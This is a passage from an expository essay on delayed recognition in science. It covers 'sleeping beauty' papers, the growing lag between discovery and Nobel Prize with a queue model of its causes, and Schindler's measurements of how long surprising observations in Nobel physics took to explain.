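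Other papers gain recognition when later work in their own field makes them relevant. The supergravity paper by Larry Romans, van Raan's most extreme case, described a model that became relevant to string theory after Joseph Polchinski rediscovered the phenomenon in 1995. According to van Raan, one of Polchinski's colleagues remembered the earlier paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute. Without that colleague, the paper might still have no citations. Deep learning has a similar case in double descent, a pattern in which a model's errors fall, rise and fall again as the model grows. Early reports of it attracted little attention until researchers rediscovered it.

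Events outside science can also bring attention to a neglected paper. Miura and colleagues found more sleeping beauties related to COVID-19 than to any other subject. One of them, a study of how the earlier SARS virus affects the brains of mice, had 26 citations up to 2019 and 306 by September 2020.

Miura and colleagues also give reason to doubt that papers from other fields awaken most sleeping beauties. For each sleeping beauty, they looked at papers published within five years of its awakening and chose the one most often cited alongside it as the "prince", the paper presumed to have awakened it. The two belonged to the same field when the prince appeared in 70.6% of cases, compared with 61.8% for random citations.

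The two results can both be correct. Ke and colleagues counted all the citations a paper received, whereas Miura and colleagues looked at a single paper that might have started the surge. A specialist could draw attention to an old paper, and researchers in other fields could then supply most of the citations. Something like this happened to Garfield's 1955 proposal for a citation index, which was rarely cited for almost 50 years. Garfield cited it in his own later articles, which were then cited in influential work on web search and on the misuse of citation statistics.

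The two studies' methods also bias their results in opposite directions. Miura and colleagues grouped papers into fields by their citation links, so papers often cited together are likely to be in the same field. Ke and colleagues used journal categories, which can place two papers on the same subject in different fields.

### Applications and patents

Many sleeping beauties become useful before they become important to theory, or without ever becoming so. In 2015, van Raan found that more than half of those in physics, chemistry and engineering were application-oriented. For example, a 1994 theoretical paper on honeycomb sheets of silicon atoms came from a telephone company. Its citations stayed low for almost 15 years, then rose sharply as researchers working on graphene, a similar sheet of carbon, took an interest.

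Patents often cite scientific papers, so they provide a separate record of use. Van Raan found that patents cited 16% of the physics sleepers, 35% of the chemistry sleepers and 29% of the engineering sleepers, compared with about 4% of all papers. The sleepers' later popularity is enough to account for this difference, without any special preference in industry for neglected work. Patents cited about 26% of all the sleepers together, compared with 29% of the papers that reached 50 citations without sleeping (22,522 of 77,420).

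Inventors sometimes find a paper before scientists do. Van Raan and Winnink found 663 medical papers that had slept for five years and been cited in patents, and 313 of these received their first patent citation during the sleep. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated B for about 853,000 papers, once from citations in other papers and once from citations in patents. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.09, so a paper can evidently be a sleeping beauty to scientists but not to inventors, or the reverse.

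It is less clear that inventors are getting faster. For sleepers in physics, chemistry and engineering, the average time to a first patent citation fell from 14.3 years for papers from 1980–1982 to 10.2 years for those from 1992–1994. But the patent data ended in 2013, so the older papers had more time to receive a first citation after 20 or 30 years and raise their group's average. Van Raan says some first citations may come after 2013, though he expects few. The average for papers that were not sleepers fell further, from 12.5 to 6.5 years.

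### Waits in years and papers that never wake

B can have a heavy tail even if waiting times do not, because B also depends on the height of the citation peak. That height has no upper limit, whereas no wait in the Web of Science data could exceed 111 years. Among the 15 highest-scoring papers, the waits run from 46 to 101 years, with a median of 67. These papers rank highest out of 22 million on Ke and colleagues' formula partly because they were recognized so slowly, so their waits are not typical.

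An average taken from a broader list can be misleading too. Miura and colleagues found a mean gap of 27.9 years between a sleeping beauty and its prince in half a century of data. When they shortened the record in five-year steps, the mean fell to 25.9, 22.7, 19.3 and 16.0 years. It stayed at about half the length of the record, which suggests that it would be much longer with another 50 years of data.

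These lists also omit every paper that has not woken. Of the papers that Glänzel and colleagues followed, 21.5% had received no citations after 21 years. Larger and more recent data sets exclude such papers. *SciSciNet*, a public collection of data for research on science, gives B for 52.7 million journal articles, all with at least one citation. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025), which studies papers that open new areas of research, applies the same restriction. A mean wait calculated only from woken papers leaves out the papers still waiting, just as a mean calculated only from solved puzzles leaves out the unsolved ones.

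Adding the missing papers as right-censored cases would not fix this, because many of them contain nothing that anyone will ever need, and nothing in a database distinguishes those from uncited papers that are ahead of their time. Unexplained phenomena are easier to count because scientists can know that an explanation is missing, as physicists did with superconductivity for 46 years.

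## The growing wait between discovery and Nobel Prize

The wait between a discovery and its Nobel Prize has grown much longer since the science prizes began in 1901. Unimportant papers complicate citation data, but they don't affect the Nobel record, because a committee of specialists has judged each winning discovery important. Researchers disagree about whether the wait has grown because of a shortage or a surplus of great discoveries, and several of the proposed causes are unrelated to how long a discovery takes to explain.

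### Dating a discovery

Measuring the wait for a prize requires the year of the discovery and the year of the award, and only the year of the award is certain. Becattini and colleagues took the year of the winning work from the Nobel Foundation's website where they could. For the rest, they searched the laureates' publications on Google Scholar and used the year of the paper most relevant to the prize. They also consulted biographies and lists of landmark papers.

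This works well when one paper contains the discovery, but much prize-winning work takes longer. Francis Halzen won the 2026 physics prize for work on detecting neutrinos from far outside the solar system. Neutrinos are particles that pass through almost everything. *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2026) dates his idea of using Antarctic ice as a detector to 1988 and the completion of the detector, IceCube, to 2011. *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Fattaruso, 2026) dates the first detections of high-energy neutrinos to 2013. The prize therefore came 38 years after the idea and 13 years after the first detections.

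The wait for the 2026 chemistry and medicine prizes also depends on which date is counted as the discovery. *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2026) traces the winning work on mirror-image molecules from an advance by Henri Kagan in 1986 to a reaction that Kenso Soai presented in 2003. The medicine prize went to Peter Hegemann, Georg Nagel and Karl Deisseroth for optogenetics, a way of controlling nerve cells with light. Népszava's *Fénnyel kapcsolják az idegsejteket* (2026) reports that Hegemann and Nagel described the light-sensitive proteins behind it in 2002 and 2003. Xinhua's *Why 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine awards optogenetics* (2026) dates the first use in nerve cells to 2005 and in living mice to 2007. The mean wait for the three 2026 prizes is 34 years counted from each prize's earliest date and about 18 from its latest.

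### Award year or discovery year

Becattini and colleagues plotted each lag against the year of the award. They point out that future awards therefore cannot change the points already on the graph.

A graph of lag by year of discovery would be misleading for recent years. It would include only discoveries that had already won, so in 2026 any discovery from 2006 on the graph would have a lag of at most 20 years. Suppose every lag from 1 to 50 years had been equally likely since 1901. The true mean would be 25.5 years, but the mean for 2006 discoveries that had won by 2026 would be 10.5. The curve would fall towards the present, and a reader could wrongly conclude that committees were speeding up.

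The award-year graph avoids this false decline, but it shows only how long past winners waited. If waits are growing, someone who makes a discovery today should expect to wait longer than this year's winner did.

### How fast the lag has grown

Becattini and colleagues modelled the lag in each field as an exponential function of the award year, t:

Δ(t) = c × e^(αt)

Here Δ is the lag in years, c is a constant that sets its overall level, and α is the growth rate. They first tried a straight line, but its errors showed a pattern and lines fitted to later periods were steeper, so they concluded that the lag was growing faster than linearly. An exponential curve fitted better, although they write in the preprint that either fit leads to essentially the same conclusions.

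The estimated growth rate is 0.012 a year for physics and 0.008 for both chemistry and medicine. At these rates, the wait doubles in about 58 years for physics and 87 for the other two (the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the rate). These estimates are loose, since the margin of error of ±0.002 on the physics and chemistry rates allows a doubling time of 50 to 69 years for physics and 69 to 116 for chemistry.

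The trend does not depend on the exponential curve, because it is also visible in the share of prizes for old and recent work.

| Field | Within 10 years, before 1940 | Within 10 years, after 1985 | After more than 20 years, before 1940 | After more than 20 years, after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

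The last figure for medicine is uncertain. The preprint and the *Physics Today* version both give 49%, but *Scientists sound alarm over long wait for Nobel prize* (Harmsen, 2014) quotes 45% from an article by Fortunato and others in *Nature*. The other five long-wait shares are identical. On either figure, about half of recent medicine prizes rewarded work more than 20 years old.

Physics changed most, partly because it started with the shortest waits. Before 1940, long waits were about twice as common in medicine as in physics. After 1985, they were somewhat more common in physics, though the three fields were fairly similar.

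### The forecast about age

Laureates have also become older. 杜 and 王 (2026), in *664位自然科学类诺奖得主，走过了怎样的基础研究之路*, put their mean age at about 50 in the early twentieth century and 67.9 from 2001 to 2026. This is partly because the prize lag has grown and partly because scientists now make their major discoveries later in life.

Becattini and colleagues also fitted exponential curves to these ages and found growth of 0.40% a year in physics, 0.34% in chemistry and 0.20% in medicine. They extended the curves to 2100 and compared them with projected life expectancy in the United States, the country with the most laureates. In physics and chemistry, the predicted age at the award exceeds life expectancy by the end of the century. Becattini and colleagues concluded that potential laureates in these fields "would most likely die before they could receive a Nobel Prize."

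If the mean age grew at the same rates from 67.9, the mean for all three sciences, it would reach about 96 in physics and 91 in chemistry by 2100. But life expectancy is a poor comparison, because it normally means expectancy at birth, which counts people who die young, whereas anyone who has made a great discovery at 45 has already survived to that age. The committees also give prizes only to living people, so if waits kept lengthening, more candidates would die before winning and the mean age of winners would level off.

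Some candidates already die before they can win. Robert Brout, one of the physicists who proposed the mechanism associated with the Higgs boson, died before Peter Higgs and François Englert won the prize for it in 2013. In 2011 the committee chose the biologist Ralph Steinman without knowing that he had died three days earlier, and let the award stand.

The graph omits discoverers who died without a prize. Unlike right-censored cases, theirs can never be resolved by a later award. Candidates facing the longest waits are the most likely to die before receiving a prize, so the measured lag is shorter than it would be if prizes could be awarded posthumously.

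### The lag since 2014

*Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*, Scientific American's reprint of a *Nature* article, extends the series to 2023. The average wait between discovery and prize had nearly doubled in 60 years. Over the previous decade, it was longest in chemistry, at 30 years, and shortest in medicine, at 26, with physics in between.

Averages for the whole history of the prizes are much lower, because they include the short waits of the early decades. Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends* (2024) measured from the earliest key research behind each award and found average waits of 21 years in chemistry and 20 in both physics and medicine. The longest waits were 49 years in chemistry, 56 in medicine and 61 in physics. *Sweden is calling* (Polemis and Stengos, 2021) found a mean of 16.9 years and a median of 15 for awards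 from 1901 to 2008. It also lists a minimum of 5 years, but that can't be right, because the prize for high-temperature superconductors was awarded in that period, one year after their discovery.

In economics, by contrast, the wait has shown no clear upward trend. The prize began in 1969, according to Reuters' *Americans Hall and Woodford win Nobel economics prize for work on stabilisation* (2026), and its laureates have waited around 30 years on average in every decade since. The committee started with a large backlog of unrewarded work going back decades, and economic theories also take a long time to test.

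The table gives lags for the nine science prizes from 2024 to 2026, counted from the earliest key work behind each one.

| Prize | Work | Earliest key work | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics 2024 | Artificial neural networks | 1982 | 42 |
| Chemistry 2024 | Protein design and structure prediction | 2003 | 21 |
| Medicine 2024 | MicroRNA, short molecules that regulate genes | 1993 | 31 |
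| Physics 2025 | Quantum effects in an electric circuit | 1984 | 41 |
| Chemistry 2025 | Metal–organic frameworks, porous materials | 1989 | 36 |
| Medicine 2025 | Regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system | 1995 | 30 |
| Physics 2026 | High-energy neutrinos from space | 1988 | 38 |
| Chemistry 2026 | Reactions that favour one mirror-image molecule | 1986 | 40 |
| Medicine 2026 | Optogenetics | 2002 | 24 |

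The mean wait from discovery to prize is about 34 years when each prize is counted once. Averaging over laureates instead gives almost 30 years for 2026. 张 (2026), in *诺贝尔自然科学奖得主的年龄与未来科研*, calculates that the six science laureates were 75.5 years old on average and had done the winning work at about 45.7.

The 2024 prizes followed one of the longest recent waits and one of the shortest. In 1982, John Hopfield described a neural network that stores patterns and recalls them from incomplete versions. In 1985, Geoffrey Hinton helped develop a related network called the Boltzmann machine. They shared the physics prize only after neural networks had become useful in science and industry. Half of that year's chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. They presented it in 2020 and won four years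 later.

Neither wait measures the time needed for an explanation. Other scientists could check AlphaFold2's predictions against structures measured in the laboratory, so its value was clear almost at once, but an accurate prediction does not explain how a protein folds. When the physics prize was awarded in 2024, after a 42-year wait, theorists still could not explain much of what neural networks do, as the ten open questions listed by Simon and colleagues show.

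### Checking the exponential forecast

The growth rates from 2014 fit the later figures reasonably well. Over 60 years, they would multiply the physics lag by about 2.1 and the lags in the other two fields by about 1.6. *Nature* found that the overall average had nearly doubled, which is perhaps slightly faster growth.

The awards since 2024 provide a rougher check. If the lags had grown at the 2014 rates from about 2018, the centre of the decade in *Nature*'s analysis, until 2025, they would have reached about 32 years in chemistry, 27 or 28 in medicine, and between 28 and 33 in physics. The means in the table above are 32 in chemistry, 28 in medicine and 40 in physics.

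Most of the large gap in physics comes from one choice of date. If Halzen's work is dated from the detections of 2013 instead of the idea of 1988, the physics mean falls from 40 years to 32. Each field has only three prizes, so the close agreement in chemistry and medicine could be luck.

These awards can't show whether the growth is exponential. Suppose the average lag is 30 years and is growing by 1.2% a year. After ten years, it would reach 33.8 years on an exponential curve and 33.6 on a straight line with the same starting slope. Individual lags vary far more than this 0.2-year difference. Polemis and Stengos report a standard deviation of about 10 years, so an average of ten prizes would typically miss the underlying mean by about 3 years. After 50 years the two curves differ by almost 7 years, but by then deaths among the candidates may have changed the shape of both.

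### Are great discoveries becoming rarer?

Becattini and colleagues think the growing lag may reflect a decline in groundbreaking discoveries. They accept that there are more scientists, that scientists live longer and that careers have changed, but they assume these changes affect all fields about equally. If so, the changes cannot explain why the lag grew faster in physics than in medicine. In the preprint, they therefore suggest that breakthroughs in fundamental science are becoming less frequent. In the published version, they say only that this may be happening in physics.

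Later figures weaken the argument. In *Nature*'s analysis, physics no longer had the longest lag, and the averages for the three fields were within four years of each other. The faster growth in physics may have been mostly catching up with fields where long waits were already more common.

Becattini and colleagues doubt the opposite explanation, that scientists produce more prize-worthy work than the committees can reward. Some major discoveries still win quickly, including graphene and the accelerating expansion of the universe. The researchers would also expect to see as many truly exceptional discoveries as before if breakthroughs were still as common, but they see fewer. Fortunato told *Nature* that "big-splash" discoveries are becoming fewer but that committees still recognise them quickly. He cited CRISPR–Cas9 gene editing, which won eight years after its development.

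The second reason depends on how exceptional recent discoveries seem, which is hard to judge fairly. Gingras and Wallace (2008) provide related data in *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners*. They ranked the 500 most-cited physicists and chemists in each year and tracked where 330 laureates fell in the rankings. From 1901 to 1945, future winners rose rapidly and peaked around the year of the prize. After 1970, this rise almost disappeared, and many winners were outside the top 500.

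Gingras and Wallace attribute the change mainly to the growth of both sciences and their division into specialties, so that no one obviously leads a whole field. They also take the lack of dominant physicists as a sign that physics has had few recent changes of paradigm, or basic framework of ideas. But their main explanation makes this inference doubtful, because in a field with hundreds of specialties, a discovery could transform one of them without making its author one of the 500 most-cited physicists.

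### A queue for prizes

A simple queue model shows how a surplus of good work would lengthen the wait. Suppose scientists make 1.5 prize-worthy discoveries a year, and the committee rewards the oldest one still waiting each year. There is no backlog at the start, and every discovery is fully understood on the day it is made.

By year t, scientists have made 1.5t discoveries and the committee has rewarded t of them. The winner in year t is therefore discovery number t, which dates from year t / 1.5, or two-thirds of t. The winner has waited the remaining third:

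wait at award = t − 2t/3 = t/3

The wait grows by a third of a year each year.

| Year | Discoveries so far | Still waiting | Years this year's winner has waited | Years a discovery made this year will wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| 60 | 90 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 90 | 135 | 45 | 30 | 45 |

The last two columns describe the same queue, but the wait grows by a third of a year annually when plotted by award year and by half a year when plotted by discovery year. In year 60, the winner has waited 20 years, while anyone who makes a discovery that year has 30 people ahead of them and will wait 30 years.

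The wait in this queue grows linearly, but Becattini and colleagues found faster growth, which a rising rate of discovery would produce. If scientists began with one prize-worthy discovery a year and that rate rose by 1% annually, the winner's wait would be about 9 or 10 years after 50 years and 31 years after 100. A small annual increase in prize-worthy discoveries is therefore enough to produce waits about as long as today's.

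A long queue is compatible with a few fast awards, such as the one for graphene, because committees don't always choose the oldest discovery. Suppose that two of every ten prizes in the original queue went to brand-new discoveries. By year 60, the other winners would wait about 23 years instead of 20, and the average wait for all winners would fall only slightly, to 18 or 19 years.

In the queue, a shortage of discoveries would eventually shorten the wait. If the number joining fell from 1.5 a year to 0.5 after year 60, the winner's wait would keep growing until year 90, because the committee would still be working through the old backlog. It would then shrink by a year every year and reach zero in year 120. Fewer discoveries can lengthen the wait permanently only if the committee keeps finding older work better than anything recent, which requires a large stock of excellent work that earlier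 committees passed over.

The physics prizes of 2024, 2025 and 2026 all went to work that began in the 1980s. This could be because the committee is working through a backlog of older discoveries, or because it found little later work worth rewarding.

The prize rules also affect the length of the queue, because a prize can reward at most two discoveries and three people. If the committee in the example rewarded two discoveries every other year and one in the years between, it would keep pace with 1.5 discoveries a year and the wait would stop growing.

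### Verification and longer lives

Some of the lag is time spent checking claims. Sven Lidin, then chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, told Harmsen that a discovery typically takes about 20 years to mature into a prize. He said many claims turn out to be less amazing than they first appear. Harmsen mentions cold fusion, which was announced in 1989 and still unconfirmed 25 years later.

Theorists proposed the Higgs mechanism in 1964, and experimenters found the particle in 2012. The prize came the next year, so verification took 48 of the 49 years between proposal and prize. But some discoveries wait long after they are confirmed. Deisseroth's team showed that optogenetics worked in nerve cells in 2005 and in living mice two years later, and the prize came 19 years after the mouse result. The committee may have wanted proof that the method was important as well as real. The Stanford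 researcher John Ioannidis told *Scientific American* that proving an impact "beyond just curiosity" takes time.

If slow verification were the main cause of the growing lag, theoretical work should be especially affected, because it often has to wait for an experiment. Polemis and Stengos found that theoretical work did wait about 3.3 years longer on average. Their tables show extra waits of 4.0 years in physics and 5.3 in chemistry, and no clear effect in medicine. Their text swaps the physics and chemistry figures.

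The extra wait for theory is too short to explain the trend. Fewer than a fifth of the laureates in the sample won for theoretical work, so an extra 3.3 years for each of them raises the overall average by less than a year. Gingras and Wallace also found that experimental results have dominated the physics prizes since the 1980s, which should have shortened the lag. But experiments may have become slower. IceCube took 25 years from idea to detection.

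People now live long enough to receive a Nobel Prize after a longer wait. Hindustan Times' *Henri Kagan wins Nobel Prize at 95* (2026) lists six laureates aged 90 or over, all of whom have won since 2007. A century ago, most people in their position would have died before the committee reached them. But longer lives can't by themselves explain why the share of physics prizes awarded within ten years of the discovery fell from 61% to 15%, because they would not make a committee pass over recent work if there were no backlog.

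Polemis and Stengos also report that scientists who make their discoveries later in life win sooner, by two to four months for each extra year of age in their main models. They conclude that committees favour older nominees. The rule against posthumous prizes would produce the same pattern without favouritism. Someone who makes a discovery at 65 is unlikely to live another 40 years to receive a prize, so long waits for older discoverers rarely appear in the data.

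The unadjusted waits in their graphs rise in all three fields. After they adjust for age at discovery, shared prizes and other factors, the trend over time becomes slightly negative. But these factors changed over the century along with the wait, so adjusting for them can remove much of the increase.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

The prize lag alone can't distinguish these causes. Splitting it at the date when other scientists confirmed the discovery would help, and so would knowing whom the committees considered.

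| Proposed cause | Discovery to confirmation | Confirmation to prize | What nomination records should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer breakthroughs | Little change | Longer | Few strong candidates with recent work |
| More worthy work than prizes | Little change | Longer | A growing number of strong candidates, old and recent |
| Slower verification | Longer | Little change | Candidates rejected for lack of evidence, then rewarded soon after confirmation |
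| Longer lives | Little change | Longer for the oldest candidates | More candidates surviving long enough to win |

The Nobel archives keep nominations closed for 50 years, so historians can now study the early part of the increase but not the awards since the mid-1970s. They could measure the time between a winner's first serious nomination and the prize. If this wait grew in the 1950s and 1960s while confirmation took no longer than before, slow verification could not be the main cause. The committees' reports on individual candidates would then help show whether the committees had too many good choices or too few.

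A more direct test would be to change the rules so that the committees could reward more discoveries each year. Extra prizes would shrink a queue caused by a surplus of discoveries, or at least stop its growth, but they would not help discoveries that were still awaiting confirmation.

For now, a surplus of prizeworthy work seems the best explanation for much of the increase. It requires only modest growth in good science, allows for occasional fast awards, and explains the convergence of the three fields without assuming that breakthroughs declined in any of them. Slow verification clearly lengthened the wait in some cases, such as the Higgs boson. A decline in breakthroughs remains possible, but the longer wait for prizes is weak evidence for it.

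### Prize lag and explanation

The prize lag starts with the winning work, which can be an observation, an explanation, an instrument or a technique. The 2026 medicine prize rewarded a tool, so its lag doesn't include a wait for an explanation. That year's chemistry prize rewarded the solution to a puzzle that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes as more than a century old: how a chemical process could come to produce only one of two mirror-image molecules. Almost all of the wait for an answer came before the winning work, so the prize lag doesn't include it.

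When a Nobel Prize is awarded for an explanation, a cautious committee considered that explanation well established by then. The date of the prize can help a historian who has no better record of when specialists accepted the explanation. A prize for an observation doesn't show when its explanation was established, because the committee may reward the observation before anyone can explain it, as it did with high-temperature superconductors.

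The average wait of 26 to 30 years is therefore a poor base rate for how long it takes to explain a new phenomenon, and its growth does not show that explanations are taking longer. In the queue model, the winner in year 60 has waited 20 years even though every discovery is understood immediately. The Nobel record is more useful when a historian also dates the explanation of each discovery, which separates the wait for understanding from the wait for the committee. Schindler's dates make this possible for the physics prizes.

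## From surprising observation to explanation in Nobel physics

Schindler's 2025 study seems to come closest to directly measuring the lag between an observation and its explanation. He dated the observation and the explanation behind 33 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in Physics. When a surprising observation came first, the median wait for an explanation was one year, but the mean was 13.1 years. He collected the dates to test a philosophical account of discovery, and that purpose affected which cases he chose and what he accepted as an explanation.

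### Kuhn's two orders of discovery

In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argues that discovering a new sort of phenomenon means recognising "both that something is and what it is". His main example is oxygen. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated red oxide of mercury and collected the gas it gave off, which he took for nitrous oxide, a gas he already knew. After more tests in 1775, he decided it was ordinary air with less phlogiston than usual. Many chemists thought burning things released phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. Antoine Lavoisier at first took the same gas for an especially pure form of air, but by 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere.

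A standard laboratory test contributed to the delay. Both men took two measures of the gas, added one of nitric oxide, and shook them together over water to see how much gas remained. They knew that ordinary air left one measure, and they expected any other gas to leave more. Oxygen also left about one measure, so they took it for air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing remained.

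Kuhn thought that chemists discovered oxygen between 1774 and 1777 or shortly afterwards, and that any more exact date would be arbitrary. In 1777, Lavoisier still wrongly believed that oxygen gas formed when a "principle of acidity" combined with caloric, a supposed substance of heat that chemists did not entirely abandon until the 1860s. The explanation lag for oxygen is about three years by Kuhn's dates, but about 90 years if the explanation has to be free of Lavoisier's errors.

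Kuhn never specified how correct an account must be to count as a discovery. Schindler points out in *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery* that Kuhn's argument depends on some such standard, since without one Priestley could claim to have discovered oxygen. Schindler's standard is that scientists must get enough of a thing's essential properties right to identify it at the time. Lavoisier meets this standard because he recognised oxygen as a substance with a specific mass. The philosopher Robert Hudson instead credits Priestley, because he thinks even mistaken concepts are enough if they let someone pick out the new thing. On Hudson's view, a discovery can be complete before anyone has explained it correctly.

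Kuhn also separated discoveries by which of their two parts came first. In an **observation-first discovery**, scientists observe an unexpected phenomenon and understand it later, as with oxygen. In a **prediction-first discovery**, theory predicts a phenomenon before they observe it, as with the chemical elements Dmitri Mendeleev predicted. Schindler's earlier paper *Scientific Discovery* calls these "that-what" and "what-that" discoveries. Only observation-first discoveries have an explanation lag.

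### How Schindler chose the cases

Each Nobel Prize has a short citation stating what it rewards, and a prize for two separate achievements has two. Schindler examined the 53 physics prizes from 1972 to 2024, which had 71 citations between them. He began with 1972 because the explanatory documents on the Nobel website start in that year. He excluded 27 citations for instruments and techniques, ten for general theoretical work and one for climate modelling. The remaining 33 concerned a new kind of thing, such as a particle, or a new property of a known kind.

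For each of the 33 discoveries, he recorded when scientists observed it and when someone developed an at least partly correct account of it. He found 19 observation-first discoveries, all of which the Nobel documents describe as surprising, and 14 prediction-first discoveries, 13 of which they describe as expected. The exception was the quantised Hall effect. Physicists had expected the conductivity of a two-dimensional material to change in steps, but the precision of the steps surprised them.

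A second person independently coded whether discoveries were described as surprising or expected, and agreed closely with Schindler. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement. This figure does not cover the dates, on which the lags depend entirely.

Some discoveries could have gone in either group. The 1975 prize rewarded work on the structure of the atomic nucleus. James Rainwater proposed an explanation for unexpected distortions in the shape of some nuclei. Aage Bohr developed it into a fuller theory, which Ben Mottelson helped to confirm. Rainwater's part of the work is observation-first, and the rest is prediction-first. Schindler put the whole discovery in the prediction-first group because the committee rewarded the theory and its confirmation but not the original observations. The 19 explanation lags therefore exclude the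 wait for Rainwater's explanation.

### The waits before and after an explanation

The table gives Schindler's figures in years, with the means in brackets.

| Interval | Observation-first (19 cases) | Prediction-first (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Observation to explanation | 1 (13.1) | – |
| Prediction to observation | – | 38 (26.9) |
| Observation to prize | 20 (30.7) | 7 (8.2) |
| Explanation or prediction to prize | 15.5 (17.6) | 52 (47.6) |

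Physicists typically explained a surprising observation far sooner than they confirmed a prediction. Schindler's explanation is that experiments such as the search for the Higgs boson are expensive and difficult, while new concepts "can be cheap" by comparison. He also suspects that the Nobel committee favours predictions that were especially hard to test. If so, 38 years overstates the usual wait to confirm a correct prediction in physics.

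The mean time from observation to explanation and the mean time from explanation to prize should add up to the mean total. For observation-first discoveries they do, since 13.1 and 17.6 years make 30.7. For prediction-first discoveries, the mean time from prediction to observation is 26.9 years and from observation to prize 8.2, which make only 35.1 years, but the mean total is given as 47.6. The mean wait for an observation would have to be 39.4 years to fit the other two figures, which would also put it close to the median of 38. Either one of the three means is wrong or they cover different sets of cases.

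For observation-first discoveries, most of the wait for a prize came after the explanation. On average, the prize came 30.7 years after the observation, and the explanation took 13.1 of those years, or 43%, though in a typical case it took far less. The wait for the 1988 prize, one of the 19 cases, was especially long for its time. Pendlebury noted in *From Discovery To Recognition* that it rewarded an experiment some 26 years old, while physics and chemistry laureates since 1945 had waited about a dozen years on average.

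A median explanation lag of one year seems to count against Kuhn's view that observation-first discoveries necessarily take time because scientists are unsure what they have found. Schindler looked for this uncertainty instead in how long the Nobel committee took to award prizes. Once a discovery had both its observation and its explanation, the median wait for a prize was 15.5 years if the observation came first and 7 years if the prediction came first. He concludes that specialists need longer to judge a new concept than to accept an observation they were expecting.

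The theorists' age may also help explain the difference. Someone whose prediction took 38 years to confirm is likely to be old by then, and the committee can't award prizes posthumously. But nine of the 14 prediction-first prizes went only to experimenters, so the theorists' age is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Ten quick explanations and nine slow ones

The waits were very uneven, with a mean 13 times the median. Schindler reports that physicists explained six of the 19 observations in the year they were made. The median wait of one year is the tenth shortest, so if the waits are whole years, the seventh to tenth must each be one year, and the ten shortest add up to four years.

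The 19 lags total about 249 years (19 × 13.1). The other nine cases account for about 245 of those years and average about 27. This calculation uses only the article's summary figures; the list of individual discoveries is in an online appendix.

The article gives dates for two of the slow nine. One is superconductivity, at 46 years. The other is CP violation, at nine years. In 1964, James Cronin and Val Fitch found that the decay of particles called kaons violates CP symmetry, the principle that physics should work the same way if one swaps particles for antiparticles and left for right. Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa explained the violation nine years later with a theory that required two undiscovered types of quark, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. The other seven cases still average about 27 years.

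The 1982 prize probably rewarded another slow explanation. *Polydoxon Transformations and Scientific Reward in Physics* (2026) lists it as Kenneth Wilson's prize for his theory of critical phenomena, which occur as a material approaches certain changes of state. Schindler says the experimenters behind this discovery had died before the award. Physicists were studying critical points in the nineteenth century. If Schindler measured the delay from then, this case could account for about 100 of the 249 years, and the six slow cases without known dates would average only about 15 years.

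If a physicist knew that a surprising new observation would eventually win a Nobel Prize, this record would suggest about an even chance of an explanation within a year. If none came in that time, the average further wait would be at least 26 years. Neither the median nor the mean describes these waits well, because many of them could be close to the 13-year mean only if others were far longer.

### Explanations that already existed

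Some explanations came quickly because a suitable theory was available before the observation. In 1968 experimenters from MIT and the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center probed the inside of protons and neutrons and found a pattern called scaling, which was the first compelling evidence for quarks. James Bjorken had predicted the pattern in 1967, but the experimenters had not set out to test his prediction and asked for his help only after seeing their results.

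Schindler counts this as observation-first because Bjorken's theory did not guide the experiment. By dates alone it would be prediction-first, with the observation coming one year later. Both classifications are reasonable, but only Schindler's adds a very short explanation lag to the set.

The lag is harder to determine for the cosmic microwave background. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported this faint radiation, which reaches Earth from all directions. A paper by Robert Dicke and colleagues, published alongside theirs, showed that heat left over from the early universe could account for it. Dating the explanation from that paper gives a lag of zero. But physicists had developed the big bang theory in the 1940s, though they had not taken it very seriously, so one could also say the explanation came about 20 years before the observation.

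Schindler writes that he used an average date for this explanation because the theory developed over decades. Any average of dates from the 1940s to 1965 falls before the observation, and he does not explain in the article how he turned that into a lag. Entering zero or a negative number would put the case among the quick explanations, while ignoring the order and entering a ten-year wait would put it among the slow ones.

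He also averaged the dates of the Homestake experiment, which ran from the 1960s to the 1990s, giving a midpoint of around 1980. Homestake detected far fewer neutrinos from the Sun than models predicted, because neutrinos can change type on their way to Earth and the early experiments detected only one type. An explanation lag should start with the first report of the shortfall. That would make this wait perhaps ten years longer and raise the mean of all 19 cases by about half a year.

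These choices affect individual lags more than the overall pattern. But they suggest that the one-year median partly measures how fast experimenters found a theory that someone else had already worked out, as with magnesium diboride.

### Identifying a thing and explaining its behaviour

Schindler's standard of correctness is suited to identifying new objects. When Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz reported a planet around the star 51 Pegasi in 1995, other astronomers suspected that pulsations of the star or spots on its surface had produced the signal. The planet was about the size of Jupiter but much too close to its star to fit existing ideas of how planets form. Theorists argued that it had formed around five times as far from its star as the Earth is from the Sun, then moved inwards. Once astronomers accepted that it was a planet, that answer met Schindler's standard, even if they still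 had much to learn about how planets migrate.

Superconductivity would have a very short lag by this standard, because Kamerlingh Onnes identified the new property almost at once: mercury, a known material, had lost its electrical resistance. Schindler instead ends the wait in 1957, when physicists could explain why the resistance disappears. If he had accepted identification here too, the mean lag of the 19 cases would be about 10.7 years instead of 13.1.

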